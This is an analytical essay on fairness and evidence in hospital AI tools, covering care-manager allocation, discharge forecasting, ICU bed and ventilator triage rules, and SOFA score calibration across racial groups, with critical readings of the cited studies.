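A calibration check would not have revealed the problem. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes an audit at the University of California, Davis, of a model that helps choose which patients get a care manager. The audit compared predicted with actual emergency visits and unplanned admissions by race, gender and neighbourhood. Such a comparison can show that a model underestimates one group's risk. But in the example of the two patients, the predictions match the outcomes in both neighbourhoods, so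 the model would pass. An auditor would also have to count how many patients in each group get help.

Rajkomar and colleagues propose equal allocation for cases like this one. Each group gets a proportionate share of the case managers' time, adjusted if necessary for differences in illness. Lowering the threshold for the poor neighbourhood to 50 per cent would put the second patient back on the list. With a fixed number of case managers, the hospital would then have to raise the threshold for the affluent neighbourhood.

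Equal allocation reduces accuracy. Half of the patients with the second patient's score will still be in hospital after two days, compared with 30 per cent of those with the first patient's score. As Rajkomar and colleagues point out, a model generally cannot both give groups equal shares and make equally reliable predictions for each, so somebody has to choose. An equal share may also be too little for the poorer group if its patients need more help to get home.

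A hospital could instead prioritise the patients whose discharge is most likely to be delayed. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* tests models that predict these delays, and finds that boosted decision trees were more accurate and fairer than logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Limited mobility, disability and dementia accounted for most of the high-risk predictions. Prioritising likely delays would therefore put people with these conditions first, whereas a program that helps the earliest leavers would tend to pass over them.

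### Why deleting the postcode may not help

Rajkomar and colleagues deliberately do not recommend the obvious remedy of removing the postcode, an approach computer scientists call unawareness. Complex models can infer characteristics they have not been given. For example, one model identified patients' sex from photographs of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do. Removing information may also make the predictions worse for everybody.

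Other entries in hospital records can act as proxy variables, which carry much of the same information as the deleted one. Suppose the model no longer has the postcode but still has the type of insurance. 80 per cent of publicly insured patients come from the poor neighbourhood, and 80 per cent of privately insured patients come from the affluent one. If insurance makes no difference within a neighbourhood, the model will predict 54 per cent for a publicly insured patient (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70) and 66 per cent for a privately insured one. The gap is narrower than it was with the postcode, but at a threshold of 60 per cent, still only the privately insured patient gets a case manager.

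Even a model with no proxies learns from past lengths of stay, which include delays that the hospital caused as well as the time patients took to recover. Rajkomar and colleagues call this label bias, which occurs when the outcome a model learns to predict does not mean the same thing for all patients. The records may also be less complete for poor patients. Chin gives the example of people who go to the university's hospitals for one admission and Cook County's public hospital for another.

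The bias can grow once a model is in use. If case managers get affluent patients home sooner, the gap between neighbourhoods widens in the records that train the next version. The hospital needs patients' postcodes to detect this, so instead of deleting them, it can keep them for checking the results even if the model does not use them for prediction.

Developers have other ways to correct a model, and *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* (Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues, 2025) uses two of them. A threshold optimiser chooses a separate threshold for each group, and the exponentiated gradient method trains the model subject to a fairness constraint.

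### What evaluations have found

Much of the recent research measures how accurate the forecasts are, but accurate forecasts free beds only if staff act on them. Wei, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, trained several kinds of model on two years of Oxfordshire records and tested them on the following year. This is a more realistic test than setting aside random patients from the same period, because hospitals apply models to patients who arrive after the training data end.

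In *Machine-learning-based hospital discharge predictions*, Levin, Barnes and colleagues (2020) studied forecasts that staff could use on ward rounds and concluded that such forecasts can help the ward team and shorten stays. Seven of the ten authors listed an affiliation with StoCastic, a Baltimore company, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation.

A newer study forecast demand for beds by predicting which emergency patients would need admission. It covered 54,000 emergency visits over 11 months in 2023, according to *AI moves beyond revenue cycle* (2026) from HFMA, an American association of health care finance managers. The median stay in the emergency department fell by 12 minutes, but the number of patients discharged from it each day did not change. This modest gain concerns time in the emergency department, not the supply of ward beds.

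Forecasts of admission can also be wrong for individual patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a model by Akhlaghi and colleagues that predicts admission using triage notes. Its negative predictive value was 89 per cent, so about 11 in every 100 patients predicted not to need admission did need it. A bed manager can plan around that error rate, but it is more worrying if staff use the prediction to send patients elsewhere.

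The risk of relying on weak comparisons is clearest at a hospital in Bradford, England, which opened an AI command centre to monitor patients and beds in real time. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* found that deaths fell after the centre's introduction, but they also fell at a control hospital without one, so the centre may not explain the whole decline. A separate analysis of the technology found no significant change in patient safety. Mortality was 0.5 per cent lower after the displays were introduced, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.3 per cent to a rise of 0.3 per cent. In related work, the same researchers found no improvement in patient flow.

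### Claims by GE HealthCare and a Texas hospital

In September 2026, the medical equipment maker GE HealthCare announced CareIntellect for Operations. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) reports the company's description of two models. One forecasts capacity shortages up to 72 hours ahead, using expected patient numbers, staffing and incoming transfers. The other estimates each patient's discharge day and updates the estimate hourly with new test results, notes and orders.

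The program also gives nurses and managers a prioritised list of recommendations. This goes further than a forecast because the order affects which patient gets attention first, so a hospital that buys the program should ask what determines it. Duke Health and The Queen's Health Systems will be the first to use the program, so the launch claims are not based on results from routine use.

University Health in San Antonio, Texas, already uses a rival product from LeanTaaS. In a webinar summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, University Health's managers said that within nine months the average stay had fallen by more than half a day, discharges had risen by 16 per cent, and the time admitted patients spent waiting in the emergency department had halved.

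The first two figures partly describe the same change. A hospital with 500 occupied beds and an average stay of five days discharges 100 patients a day. If the average stay falls to four and a half days and the beds remain full, it discharges 111. Discharges also rise when admissions rise, as they did at University Health.

The managers said that the daily forecast of discharges was usually within about five patients of the actual number. This accuracy is harder to achieve in a larger hospital. In a hospital with 150 patients, each with a 20 per cent chance of leaving on a given day, a forecast of 30 discharges every day would be within five on about seven days in ten, without using any information about individual patients. One manager added that on most days the hospital discharged more patients than forecast. Staff were using the dashboards to track discharge targets, so they may have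 been working to beat the forecast, which makes its accuracy harder to judge.

University Health compared its results only with its own past results, which cannot show what would have happened without the software. The hospital also set up a command center, held its morning meetings earlier and matched staffing to expected demand, and any of these changes could have shortened stays. If it bought the software during an unusually bad period, some improvement was likely anyway. The published summary gives no figures on which groups of patients benefited or on readmissions, which would help to show whether patients went home too soon.

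### How much of this step to delegate

Forecasting discharges is a good task to delegate because staff must do it often and dislike it. UnityPoint Health, an American hospital group, asked clinicians to record an expected discharge date for every patient. They did so for fewer than 60 per cent, according to Health Catalyst, a software company that presents its own model as the solution and claims that the model saved 5,000 hours of nursing work. Wei and colleagues describe the estimates that clinicians do make as often inconsistent and imprecise.

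The forecasts are also easy to check, because a hospital learns within days whether a patient left on the predicted date. It can then compare thousands of predictions with outcomes each month and correct the model. Few other precursor decisions offer such quick feedback. If a triage score keeps a patient out of intensive care, for example, nobody learns how she would have done there.

Staff can keep their own judgement as a second check. At Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut, doctors set an expected discharge date after discussion with the ward team, then compare it with the model's prediction. If the two differ, the team looks for an obstacle it could remove, according to the hospital's account in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). The comparison is most useful if doctors set their date before they see the prediction, since automation bias could otherwise draw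 them towards the model's date.

The case for caution is that forecasts can affect which patients get help. Staff will notice if a patient who was supposed to leave on Tuesday is still there on Wednesday. They are much less likely to notice a patient who left on Friday, as the model predicted, but could have left on Tuesday with a case manager's help. Counting case managers' visits by neighbourhood would reveal a lopsided pattern. A randomised trial could show whose stays the forecasts shorten, and one of the developers at NYU Langone hopes for a trial that displays the predictions for some patients and hides them for others. American hospitals would have to make such checks voluntarily, since the country's medical-device regulator has no authority over this kind of software, according to Becker's *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech*.

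## Choosing patients for the last intensive-care bed

Even with a perfect discharge forecast, a hospital may have too few free intensive-care beds, and somebody then has to choose between patients. Frej and colleagues, at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, designed their 2021 model for making this choice among patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19. It ranks patients by how much intensive care is expected to raise their chance of survival, and recommends those who would benefit most.

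### The 2021 decision model

A doctor enters the number of patients and the number of free beds, which is smaller. The doctor, rather than the software, then estimates each patient's chance of survival in intensive care and outside it. The three doctors who advised on the design were more comfortable with words than numbers, so the software offers five choices, from "very low" (0 to 20 per cent) to "very high" (80 to 100 per cent), each covering 20 percentage points.

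The model assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, for every patient and in either place. Let *p* be a patient's chance of survival in intensive care and *q* the chance outside it, and let *x* be 1 if the patient gets a bed and 0 if not. The objective function is the expected number of survivors:

Σ [*x* *p* + (1 − *x*) *q*] = Σ *q* + Σ *x* (*p* − *q*)

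The sum of the *q* values is the same whoever gets the beds, so the program only has to find the patients with the largest *p* − *q*, which a person could do by sorting a list.

Most of the computing deals with the vagueness of the words. The program draws a random probability from each range, finds the best set of patients, and repeats this many times. A patient's robustness index is the share of runs in which that patient is in the best set. Frej and colleagues illustrate this with five imaginary patients, three beds and 100,000 runs:

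| Patient | Survival in intensive care | Survival outside | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very high | high | 9% |
| 2 | very high | medium | 95% |
| 3 | high | low | 92% |
| 4 | low | very low | 10% |
| 5 | medium | very low | 93% |

The program recommends patients 2, 3 and 5. Patient 1 misses out because she would probably survive anyway. Patient 4 misses out although intensive care would raise his chance from about 10 per cent to about 30. The formula gives this gain the same value as raising patient 1's chance from 70 per cent to 90, but a doctor who gives priority to the worst off would disagree.

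An index of 95 per cent means that the vagueness of the words rarely changes the result, assuming that the doctor picked the right words. It does not mean that the choice is 95 per cent certain to be right. The paper also does not explain why the indexes for patients 2, 3 and 5 range from 92 to 95. Each of these patients has two estimates that lie two steps apart, so their possible benefits follow the same distribution, and over 100,000 runs their indexes should differ by only a fraction of a percentage point.

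The doctor can change any estimate and record how confident they are in it, though the published formulas do not use that rating. The utilities are adjustable too, but Frej and colleagues want analysts or medical experts to help set them. The doctor makes the final allocation, and need not follow the recommendation or tell the program whether they intend to. The model does not consider length of stay or remaining years of life. Its only constraint on numbers is that the program must fill every bed.

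The five-patient example is the only test in the paper. Frej and colleagues give no results from real patients and no comparison with the choices doctors make unaided. Anyone could use the program for free on a website, which stored each case for later research.

### How well doctors estimate the benefit

The recommendation can be no better than the doctor's estimates. Escher, Ricou and colleagues (2018), in *ICU physicians’ and internists’ survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission*, collected very similar estimates for 201 patients on general medical wards at the Geneva University Hospitals whose doctors had requested an intensive-care consultation. An intensive-care doctor and the ward's internist each put the patient's chance of survival in one of five bands, once assuming admission to intensive care and once assuming the patient stayed on the ward.

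The researchers measured accuracy by how often a doctor had given a higher chance of survival to a patient who survived than to one who died. Guessing would score 50 per cent. For patients who went to intensive care, the internists scored 76 per cent and the intensive-care doctors 63 per cent. For those who stayed on the ward, the scores were 74 and 69 per cent. The intensive-care doctors were nevertheless more confident. They gave ten of the patients who stayed on the ward less than a 10 per cent chance of surviving there, and four of the ten survived.

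The two groups also disagreed about who would benefit. Intensive-care doctors expected intensive care not to improve survival for 31 per cent of patients, while internists expected this for only 12 per cent. Escher and colleagues could not settle who was right. Each patient either went to intensive care or did not, so they could check only one of each doctor's two survival estimates, and not the difference between them, which the 2021 model uses. They also questioned the doctors after the consultation, when a few patients may already have died, which could have made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

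Verbal categories add another error. Suppose a patient has a 60 per cent chance of survival in intensive care and a 40 per cent chance outside it, so the true benefit of intensive care is 20 percentage points. Both figures lie on the border between two of the model's verbal categories. The average benefit in the simulation is 40 percentage points if the doctor enters "high" and "low", but zero if the doctor enters "medium" for both.

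### Four rules for two patients

Call this patient A, and suppose that she and patient B both need the last bed:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Survival outside it | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Days in the bed | 4 | 16 |
| Remaining life-years if they survive | 10 | 40 |

Assume that these numbers are exact, that neither patient can wait, and that each needs the bed for the stated time whether they live or die. Four reasonable rules then split evenly between the two patients:

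| Rule | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest survival | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Expected benefit | 0.20 | 0.40 | B |
| Benefit per bed-day | 0.05 | 0.025 | A |
| Life-years gained per bed-day | 0.5 | 1.0 | B |

The last row shows each patient's expected benefit times their remaining life-years, divided by their days in the bed, which is 0.20 × 10 / 4 for A and 0.40 × 40 / 16 for B.

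#### Highest survival

This rule rests on the moral claim that a scarce bed should go to someone who is likely to survive intensive care. In *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) compare a patient who has a 90 per cent chance of recovery on a ventilator with one who has a 10 per cent chance. Treating ten people like the first saves nine lives, and treating ten like the second saves one.

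That arithmetic assumes everybody dies without the ventilator. The strongest objection to the rule is that it counts people who would have survived anyway as saved by the bed. The expected number of survivors is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 if A gets the bed and 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 if B gets it.

In December 2022, Germany made survival chances the legal basis for choosing patients in shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree. In November 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court published an order that voided the rule because the federal parliament had no power to make it. The court did not decide whether the criteria were acceptable, and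 a 2021 ruling still requires lawmakers to protect disabled people in such a shortage.

Disability affects selection by survival probability even when it is not a listed criterion, because some disabilities lower the chance of survival. In *Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post triage methods*, repeated selection by survival probability reduced deaths within intensive care for every group, but the unit refused or discharged disabled and previously ill patients disproportionately often. Deaths within the unit are an incomplete measure because a unit can lower them by turning away the patients most likely to die.

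*Frailty Triage* proposes a useful check, called triage equivalence, for hidden discrimination. People with a frailty score of 5 who need intensive care have about a 50 per cent chance of living another year. If a hospital refuses them because of that prognosis, it should also refuse patients who are not frail but have the same prognosis. If it is unwilling to do so, it is refusing the frail patients because of their frailty rather than their prognosis.

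#### Expected benefit

One view is that every life counts equally, so the bed should go to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise most. The *Israeli Position Paper* on the pandemic likewise recommends that doctors compare patients by expected benefit.

The strongest objection is that this rule is based on only one use of the bed, and admitting B may mean refusing several people who have not yet arrived. B would occupy the bed for 16 days. Four patients like A could use it in turn during that time, for a total benefit of 0.80, twice B's.

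The rule also works against people with disabilities if doctors underestimate how much treatment would help them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore requires reasonable accommodations in the scoring. In its guidance on scarce treatment, HHS notes that hospitals may need to modify SOFA and similar tools for patients with disabilities.

#### Benefit per bed-day

Dividing by length of stay treats time in the bed as the scarce resource. Savulescu and colleagues imagine a hospital that can save either one patient who needs a ventilator for four weeks or four patients who need it for a week each. They conclude that doctors should take duration into account.

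The claim depends on whether more patients like A will need the bed. If she is the only one, giving her the bed adds 0.20 expected survivors and then leaves it empty for 12 days, while giving it to B adds 0.40. Treating two patients like A in succession would match B's 0.40, and treating three would exceed it. A program that divides benefit by bed-days assumes that another patient will always need the bed, which is likely at the peak of a pandemic but much less so as it recedes.

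The disability objection is strongest here. If B needs 16 days because of a disability, the rule denies her the bed because she is disabled, even though she would gain twice as much as A. HHS forbids allocation based on a judgement that a person's disability will require more treatment resources. During the pandemic, its Office for Civil Rights also helped a number of authorities revise their crisis plans. According to the office's *Civil Rights and COVID-19*, the revised plans prohibited duration of need as a criterion.

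*Valuing lives*, a legal analysis of public health emergencies, is less categorical. A disabled patient could plausibly describe extra ventilator time as a reasonable modification that gives them access to the same benefit as everyone else. The argument weakens as the extra time grows, and the case law is unclear. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* found that the American states of Alaska, Arkansas and Michigan instead gave lower priority to patients with severe underlying disease who had a poor long-term prognosis or continuing needs such as dialysis. They had modelled the wording on a procedure from Minnesota, which has since dropped it.

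One compromise is to use length of stay only to choose between patients who are otherwise alike. Hulsbergen, Eijkholt and colleagues (2020), writing on behalf of Europe's neurosurgical societies in *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, accept this when the patients have similar prognoses and their lengths of stay differ greatly. This rule would not apply to A and B, because their prognoses are too far apart.

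#### Life-years gained per bed-day

This rule is based on the further claim that saving somebody for 40 years does more good than saving somebody for ten. Savulescu and colleagues defend the use of life expectancy on utilitarian grounds and deny that it is unfair to the old, because age matters only as a guide to how long the benefit will last. In the example, B gets the bed if she has more than twice as many remaining years as A. If B had only 15 years left, the bed would go to A.

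Older people can object that they would lose almost every such comparison, even if the formula doesn't include age. Ten years may be all that A has, and they matter as much to her as 40 years do to B. *Civil Rights and COVID-19* reports that the revised American plans prohibited using long-term life expectancy as a criterion. It also quotes recommendations from national organisations that would let doctors consider age in limited circumstances, when it helps predict whether a patient will die in hospital or soon after leaving.

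Hulsbergen and colleagues consider almost exactly this formula and reject it as "overly calculating". They count a year of an 80-year-old's life as equal to a year of anyone else's, and accept that younger patients will usually have more years to gain. But they object to fine distinctions between individuals, because estimates of the years each patient would gain are uncertain. The formula would also give lower priority to people who are already disadvantaged, since poorer people and some racial minorities have shorter life expectancies.

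Some disabilities also shorten life, so the disability objection applies again. It becomes stronger if the designer adjusts life-years for quality, because a year with a disability may then count for less than a year without one. The proposed text in HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) prohibits providers that receive federal money from denying treatment because they believe a disabled person's life has less value. According to ACL, the department's agency for older and disabled people, the final rule also prohibits denying or limiting care by using any tool that discounts the value of extending life because of disability.

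A hospital cannot choose between the four rules using data alone, but it can ask clinicians and the public how much weight each criterion deserves.

### When to hold the bed empty

The 2021 model compares patients who are all waiting at the same time. Intensive-care staff, like the bed managers at Kettering, also have to allow for patients who have not arrived yet.

Suppose A, with a benefit of 0.20, is the only patient waiting, and a later patient who would gain 0.40 has probability *r* of arriving in time. Giving the bed to A adds 0.20 expected survivors and holding it adds 0.40*r*, so holding is better only if *r* exceeds one half. In general, *r* has to exceed the present patient's benefit divided by the later patient's. If B were waiting instead of A, holding the bed for somebody who would gain 0.40 could never be better, since B would gain as much without the risk that the later patient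 doesn't arrive in time.

"In time" means during the four days A would occupy the bed. If such patients arrive at random, once every five days on average, the chance of at least one arriving in those four days is 55 per cent, so holding the bed is slightly better. If they arrive once every six days on average, the chance is 49 per cent, so A should have the bed.

The calculation also assumes that A has no later chance of a bed, that no other bed will become free, that staff will not move A once she is admitted, and that at most one later patient will come. Length of stay plays no part beyond A's four days. Relaxing these assumptions changes the answer:

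- **A can wait.** Suppose she could still have the bed if nobody else comes, but the delay would halve her benefit to 0.10. Holding then adds 0.40*r* + 0.10(1 − *r*), which is better than 0.20 once *r* exceeds one third.
- **Another bed may open.** Suppose there is an independent 25 per cent chance that a second bed will be ready for the later patient. A reserved bed is then less useful, and *r* has to exceed two thirds.
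- **Staff can move A.** They could admit her now and give the bed to the later patient on arrival. Even if A gained nothing from an interrupted stay, the total would be 0.20(1 − *r*) + 0.40*r*. That is at least as good as either of the other options, whatever the value of *r*.

Moving A therefore seems best in theory, and Savulescu and colleagues think doctors should be prepared to do it. Their principle, which they call temporal neutrality, is that when a patient arrives should not affect who gets treated. They acknowledge that many doctors and families think withdrawing treatment is worse than never starting it. Germany's voided law prohibited taking a bed from one patient to give it to another. Emergency ventilator rules that require repeated reassessment of patients raise the same question.

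Where staff cannot move patients, holding a bed for a later patient can mean letting patient A die near an empty one. Savulescu and colleagues point out that people care more about an identifiable patient than about a statistical one, and regard this as a bias. A doctor may reply that A certainly needs the bed, while the later patient is only predicted to arrive.

Frej and colleagues' program cannot keep a bed empty, because the number of patients admitted must equal the number of beds. Even if it could admit fewer, it would still give a free bed to anyone with a positive benefit, because an empty bed has no value in the objective function. The designer could add an imaginary patient whose benefit is 0.40*r*, much as the designers in Aachen added an imaginary ward. If *r* were 0.6, the imaginary patient's benefit would be 0.24, enough to keep A out but not B.

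### Why a more accurate predictor may not help

Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explains why replacing the doctors' estimates with a more accurate predictor may do nothing to improve these choices. The paper is a theoretical proposal that Ferzana has tried only on simulated patients.

The framework for "allocation-aware" healthcare AI extends expected benefit to any scarce resource. A program estimates how much each patient would gain from each bed, test or hour of a clinician's time, then allocates them to maximise the total gain within the available capacity. A better prediction has value only if it changes who gets what. Ferzana measures this value with the expected value of information, which is the expected result of the best choice made with the information minus that of the best choice made without it.

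Suppose A and B are again ranked by expected benefit, and a new test can reveal whether A's benefit is 0.10 or 0.30, each equally likely. The test makes the prediction for A much more accurate, but B's 0.40 is higher in both cases. The information therefore has no value for this decision, because B gets the bed whatever the result.

Suppose that intensive care would ensure the survival of one in three patients like A and make no difference to the others. A's average benefit is still 0.20, but the test can show whether it is 0.60 or zero. The bed should go to A instead of B if the test shows 0.60, which happens one time in three. The expected benefit with the test is (1/3 × 0.60) + (2/3 × 0.40), or about 0.47, compared with 0.40 without it. The test therefore adds about 0.07 expected survivors each time the hospital faces this choice. It would add none if two beds were free, because the hospital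 would admit both patients anyway.

A predictor can also accurately predict the wrong quantity, as with the discharge forecasts in Chicago. Even if the forecasts of survival in intensive care, 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, were perfect, a hospital that ranked patients by them would still give the bed to A.

Ferzana's simulation has 500 patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. One policy gives patients these resources if their predicted risk is above a threshold, until the resources run out. Another ranks patients by how much each resource would reduce their risk, weighted by severity. Both policies used equally accurate risk predictions, but ranking by benefit produced 18 to 25 per cent more utility.

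This is weak evidence that the approach would work in a hospital. The simulation scores the policies largely on the quantity that the benefit policy sets out to maximise, so that policy was expected to win. The policy also relies on estimates of what each resource would do for each patient, which doctors in Geneva could not check. The simulation did not test whether better estimates are worth more under scarcity, because it never varied the accuracy of the predictions. The policy's advantage did grow as resources became scarcer, and Ferzana takes this as support for the claim.

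Escher and colleagues' findings show another way a hospital can fail to make full use of accurate predictions. Once the internists' predictions were taken into account, those of the intensive-care doctors did not improve the forecast of who would survive. Yet admission depended much more on what the intensive-care doctors expected than on the internists' better predictions.

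## Learning ventilator triage rules from patient data

The 2021 decision model compares patients once, when a bed is free. But a patient's prospects change during treatment, and a hospital that reassesses her after two days knows more than it did at admission. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) used hospital records to learn a rule for a series of allocation decisions. Their method suits any single scarce resource, including intensive-care beds, but they tested it on ventilators for COVID-19 patients.

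### One patient, three decisions

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when each decision changes the chances of what happens next. It follows one patient, whose state consists of her SOFA score and whether that score has risen or fallen since the last decision. Some versions also include her age or other illnesses.

Staff make a decision when a patient first needs a ventilator, and again after 48 and 120 hours on it. They can give or refuse the ventilator at first, and continue or withdraw it later. After each decision, the patient moves to a new state, leaves hospital alive, or dies. The researchers estimated the probability of each transition from how often it occurred in the records.

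The records don't show what happens to patients who are taken off a ventilator early, because doctors had removed ventilators only when it was safe or the patient had died. The researchers therefore assumed the same probability of death for every such patient. Their clinical colleagues thought 90 or 95 per cent was reasonable, but they used 99 per cent for the main results.

The program minimises an expected penalty rather than maximising a reward. The penalty is 1 for survival and 100 for death. To discourage long ventilator use, both values rise by 10 per cent at each later stage, so a death after more than 120 hours on the ventilator has a penalty of 121.

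The model follows only one patient, so it represents scarcity with a discount rather than by counting free ventilators. If a patient dies after staff refuse or withdraw a ventilator, the model divides the cost of her death by 1.5. If she survives without one, it multiplies the cost of survival by 1.5.

The discount is a strong moral assumption. If 99 per cent of refused patients die and later reassessment is ignored, refusal at the first decision carries an average penalty of about 66 (0.99 × 66.7 + 0.01 × 1.5). If *d* is the patient's chance of dying on the ventilator, a short stay carries a penalty of 100*d* + (1 − *d*), so refusal has the lower penalty once *d* exceeds 66 per cent. For a stay of more than 120 hours, the threshold is 54 per cent. Two thirds of the patients in the study died, so the discount puts the threshold close to the average patient's risk.

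A discount of 5 would lower the borderline for a short stay from 99 per cent without the discount to 19 per cent. Yet Grand-Clément and colleagues report that varying the discount from 1 to 5 left the learned rule unchanged for almost all the other costs they tried. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, and the paper does not explain it.

### Why the rule is a decision tree

The usual way to solve such a model is to work backwards. The program finds the better action in every state at 120 hours, uses those results to choose at 48 hours, and then does the same for the first decision. This gives the best policy for the model, but because it treats each state separately, the policy need not follow any pattern and could refuse a patient with a score of 9 while accepting one with a score of 10.

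Staff would have to use the triage rule under great stress, and the public would have to be able to debate the factors it uses, such as age. The researchers therefore required a decision tree at each stage, a short series of questions such as "is the score at least 11?" All patients with the same answers get the same treatment.

Computing the best policy and then simplifying it does not work well, because its first decision is best only if the hospital also follows the policy's later decisions. The algorithm instead fits a tree to the last decision, recalculates the costs, and then fits a tree to the decision before it. This gives a good tree but not necessarily the best one, which is very hard to compute.

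Once ventilators run out, the tree that uses only SOFA excludes patients with a score of 11 or more, and those with 10 or more at reassessment.

New York State's 2015 guideline, which the researchers used for comparison, has more categories. Patients with scores from 1 to 7 have the highest priority, and those with scores from 8 to 11 have the middle priority. Patients with scores above 11 get no ventilator, nor do those with a score of 0, who supposedly do not need one. At 48 and 120 hours, patients whose scores are not improving drop to the middle priority if they score below 8 and to the lowest if they score from 8 to 11. Patients in either group can then lose their ventilator to a newcomer with a higher priority.

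### Estimated deaths in the Bronx

The data cover 807 COVID-19 patients put on ventilators at three Montefiore hospitals in the Bronx between March and May 2020, of whom 543 died. The hospitals used up to 253 ventilators at once for these patients but never ran out, so never had to apply a triage rule.

To imitate a shortage, the researchers drew arrivals at random from the same patients and limited the number of ventilators. Under first come, first served, newcomers got a ventilator only when one became free, and nobody lost one. With 180 ventilators, and 99 per cent of excluded patients assumed to die, the average results were:

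| Rule | Deaths | Deaths above 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guideline | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Decision tree using SOFA | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best policy without the tree restriction | 568.5 | 25.5 |

New York's guideline saved two or three more people than ignoring prognosis did. The tree saved about 11, roughly a quarter of the deaths the shortage caused under first come, first served.

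New York's rule did worst at the first decision. More than 40 per cent of the patients it refused at that point had survived on a ventilator in real life, compared with 33 per cent of all patients, so refusing people at random would have been better. The researchers attribute this to the guideline having been written for hurricanes and influenza. The zero category may also have contributed. At least a quarter of these patients had a score of 0 or 1 when doctors intubated them, and the simulated guideline refused those who scored 0 although they plainly needed a ventilator.

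*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the tree with a neural network that considers all patients together. Each day, the network takes in the condition of everyone in the unit and estimates how much a ventilator would improve each patient's outcome. Available ventilators go to the patients with the highest estimates. The network is trained with a reward of 1 for each survivor and −1 for each death, with a small penalty for using a ventilator.

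Li and colleagues also penalise the program if the racial mix of ventilated patients differs from that of arrivals, which is similar to the equal allocation proposed for Chicago's case managers. The printed formula adds this penalty to the reward, which would encourage unequal shares, so a minus sign is presumably missing. Li and colleagues report fewer deaths and more equal allocation than under existing protocols.

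### How well SOFA predicts death

SOFA gives 0 to 4 points each for blood pressure, blood oxygen, creatinine (for the kidneys), bilirubin (for the liver), platelets, and consciousness. The total ranges from 0 to 24, and a higher total means worse organ failure. The score is quick to calculate and does not depend on the disease, so planners can adopt it before anyone knows much about a new epidemic. According to Grand-Clément and colleagues, 15 of the 26 American states with triage guidelines used it. But its designers meant it for monitoring patients with sepsis, not for choosing between patients.

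SOFA's accuracy depends heavily on which patients it has to rank. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that SOFA scored between 73 and 79 per cent for most ethnic groups in two large American intensive-care databases, which include many patients who were never close to death. The scores use the same measure that the Geneva researchers used for doctors, on which guessing scores 50 per cent.

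A triage team would have to choose among patients who all need life support. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied 7,660 such patients at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest. Ninety per cent of the admissions involved a positive COVID-19 test. They built their models on data from 12 of the hospitals and tested them on the other ten, where SOFA scored 54 per cent. New York's three categories scored 51 per cent, barely better than chance.

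Adding age raised the score to 62 per cent (the abstract's figure of 66 is for the hospitals where the researchers built the model). Without age, the predictions were badly calibrated. SOFA predicted that 13 per cent of patients under 40 would die, and 5 per cent did. It predicted 14 per cent for those over 80, and 31 per cent died. Part of that gap may reflect choices about care rather than illness, because the study counted a transfer to a hospice as a death.

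Age had the opposite effect in the Bronx, where a tree that used both SOFA and age led to more deaths than one that used SOFA alone. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest that age may be a poor predictor, but the survivors in their data were six years younger on average than the patients who died. They also suggest, more convincingly, that dividing 807 patients into more groups leaves too few in each to estimate outcomes.

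#### Calibration by race

*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared Black and white patients with the same scores, using 2014 and 2015 records of 95,549 intensive-care patients at 118 American hospitals. In New York's top category, 4.0 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 5.1 per cent of white patients. The score therefore overstated Black patients' risk relative to that of white patients.

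One likely cause is creatinine, which tends to be higher in Black patients than in white patients whose kidneys work equally well. At the same kidney score, Black patients had 9 per cent lower odds of death. The platelet score was wrong in the other direction.

The score was less accurate for one group, even though nearly equal shares of Black (82.5 per cent) and white (83.0 per cent) admissions were in New York's top category. Comparing how many patients of each race fall into each category would therefore not have revealed the problem, which is the reverse of the one in Chicago.

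Miller and colleagues also estimated how many Black patients the score would wrongly disadvantage. They raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, the change needed to give those who qualified the same death rate as white patients who qualified. In a severe shortage under New York's categories, the higher cut-off would have moved 1,501 of 16,688 admissions, or 9 per cent, into the top category.

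That figure may be too high, because it compares the average risk of everyone who qualifies, whereas a triage error affects patients near the cut-off. Before adjustment for differences between hospitals, Black patients had significantly lower mortality only at scores of 0 to 3 and 5, well below New York's cut-off of 8. In the middle category, with scores of 8 to 11, mortality was slightly higher for Black patients than for white patients (22.2 against 21.1 per cent).

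These patients fell ill before the pandemic, but studies of COVID-19 patients have found similar results. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients in five hospitals of the Yale New Haven system were more likely than white patients to have a SOFA score of 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, a study of the same health system, also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in deaths.

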